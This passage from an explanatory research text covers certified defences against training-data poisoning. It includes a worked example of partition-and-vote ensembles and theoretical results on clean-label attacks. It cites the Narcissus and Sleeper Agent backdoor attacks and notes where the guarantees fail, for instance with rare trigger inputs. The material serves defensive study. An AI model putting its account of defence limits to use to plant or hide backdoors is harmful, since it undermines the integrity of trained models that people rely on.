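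The calculation always produces a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues proved that the estimate is accurate only if the trait transfers consistently and independently of the skills. They didn't test backdoors, whose effects depend on a trigger and may be less consistent across datasets.

### Guarantees against a limited number of poisons

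All of these defences could fail against a new attack. A vote among models trained on separate data gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's method. Levine and Feizi described such a defence for neural networks in 2020. The developer uses a fixed rule to divide the training set into groups, trains one model on each group, and takes the most common prediction. Each poisoned example can therefore affect only the model trained on its group.

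Suppose the developer divides 50,000 images into 250 groups of 200. For a certain test image, 170 models vote "truck", 50 vote "bird" and 30 vote for other classes. Each added poison can change at most one vote, and changing a vote from "truck" to "bird" reduces the lead by two. After 59 such changes, "truck" would still win by 111 votes to 109, and it would take a 60th to produce a tie. If the training set contains no more than 59 added poisons, the models would therefore also have chosen "truck" without them. (An altered image can count as two poisons if the alteration moves it to another group.)

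The guarantee applies to each test image separately, including one with a trigger, regardless of whether the labels are correct or the trigger is hidden. It would cover the 25 poisons of Narcissus in this example, but not the 500 of Sleeper Agent, which could reach all 250 groups. It also guarantees only that the poisons didn't change the prediction, which could still be wrong. Models that train on 200 images each will make many mistakes. Using 50 groups of 1,000 images should make the individual models more accurate, but then even a unanimous vote protects against only 24 poisons.

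In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study what any learning algorithm can achieve when an attacker adds correctly labelled examples to the training set. They call a test input attackable if some set of such examples would make the algorithm misclassify it, and they aim to keep the share of attackable inputs small.

In one dimension, correct labels restrict the attacker severely. Suppose every number above 0.5 is positive, and the clean examples closest to the boundary are 0.48 (negative) and 0.53 (positive). An algorithm that puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.505, correctly labels 0.51 as positive. If the attacker adds 0.4999 with its correct label, "negative", the boundary moves to about 0.515 and the algorithm labels 0.51 as negative. But no correctly labelled example can make it misclassify a number outside the gap between 0.48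 and 0.53, and this gap shrinks as clean data accumulates.

With more dimensions, the attacker can also tilt the boundary. Blum and colleagues prove that if examples can lie arbitrarily close to the true boundary, no algorithm can reliably keep the share of attackable inputs small for linear classifiers in general, however much clean data it has. A gap between the classes makes this possible, but the data required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some algorithms that are optimal when there is no attacker, such as support vector machines, can still leave a large share of inputs attackable.

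Defence is easier if the attacker can add at most t examples. The amount of clean data required then grows only roughly in proportion to t, for any class of models of limited complexity (finite VC dimension). For an intuition, suppose the data is split into groups, a model is trained on each, and the models vote. The number of groups has to grow with t for the clean models to outvote the poisoned ones, but each group can stay the same size.

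These results concern the share of naturally occurring inputs that an attacker could make the model misclassify. Even a very low share wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because pictures with the attacker's trigger may be too rare in ordinary data to change the share much.
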